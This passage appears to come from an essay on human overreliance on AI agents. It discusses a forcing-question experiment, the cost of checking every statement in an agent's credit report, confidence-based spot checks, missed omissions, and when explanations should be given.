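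*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes closer to this situation. The researchers gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or reorganizing the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, an AI produced a plan and a draft that followed it. Three of the five plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. Participants rated how ready the work was, answered any forcing questions and then rated it again.

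The researchers compared two kinds of forcing question. For the first, people had to choose a step in the plan and work out what the AI had assumed. For the second, they had to choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. Some participants answered both kinds, and a control group answered neither.

The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Asking both questions was no better and may have been worse. Participants nevertheless considered the what-if question more helpful, so here too their opinions did not match what worked best.

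The longest draft had only 651 words, and people reviewed all five tasks in about an hour. The drafts always followed the plans. Ghosh and colleagues deliberately left out cases where the AI makes a mistake while carrying out a good plan. An agent that works for hours has many chances to make such mistakes, and questions about the plan would not necessarily reveal them.

Checking everything is often impractical. Suppose a credit report contains 200 statements, each with an independent 99% chance of being right. On average two are wrong, and the chance that the whole report is correct is 13%. At two minutes per check, the officer needs almost seven hours. Linking every statement to a quotation from its source document could make checking much faster. The fact-checking study suggests that these links would cause less overreliance than adding the agent's own verdict on whether each statement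 is correct.

The officer could also check only the statements the agent is least confident about. In the fact-checking study, this approach made the combined system more accurate than the AI alone. But judging from the reported figures, about three quarters of the system's remaining errors were in sentences that the AI was confident about and had judged without any human vote. An officer who checked only the low-confidence statements would miss such errors too, so it would be sensible to check a random sample of the confident ones as well.

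Neither method reveals what the agent left out. If the agent never looked for a second mortgage, the report won't mention one or cite a source to check. The officer might catch such omissions by listing the checks the report should contain before opening it, then looking for each one. This version of deciding first takes a few minutes, whereas forming an independent judgement would mean repeating hours of work. It extends the forcing experiments and still needs its own test.

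Signs of an agent's weaknesses also become harder to interpret. Building a record of its performance on similar cases requires many comparable tasks with known results, and the record may no longer apply after the agent changes. Agreement between several agents is weak evidence that they are right if they all use the same model, because they may share its errors. The car experiment suggests that people would find such agreement reassuring anyway.

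The timing of explanations matters more for an agent than for a single prediction. Beretta and Rinzivillo point out that explanations before the work starts can overload people, and explanations during the work can distract them. Explanations afterwards come too late to prevent harm. The officer can still reject a bad draft of a credit report, but if the agent can also send the refusal letter, the officer has to review its work before the letter goes out.
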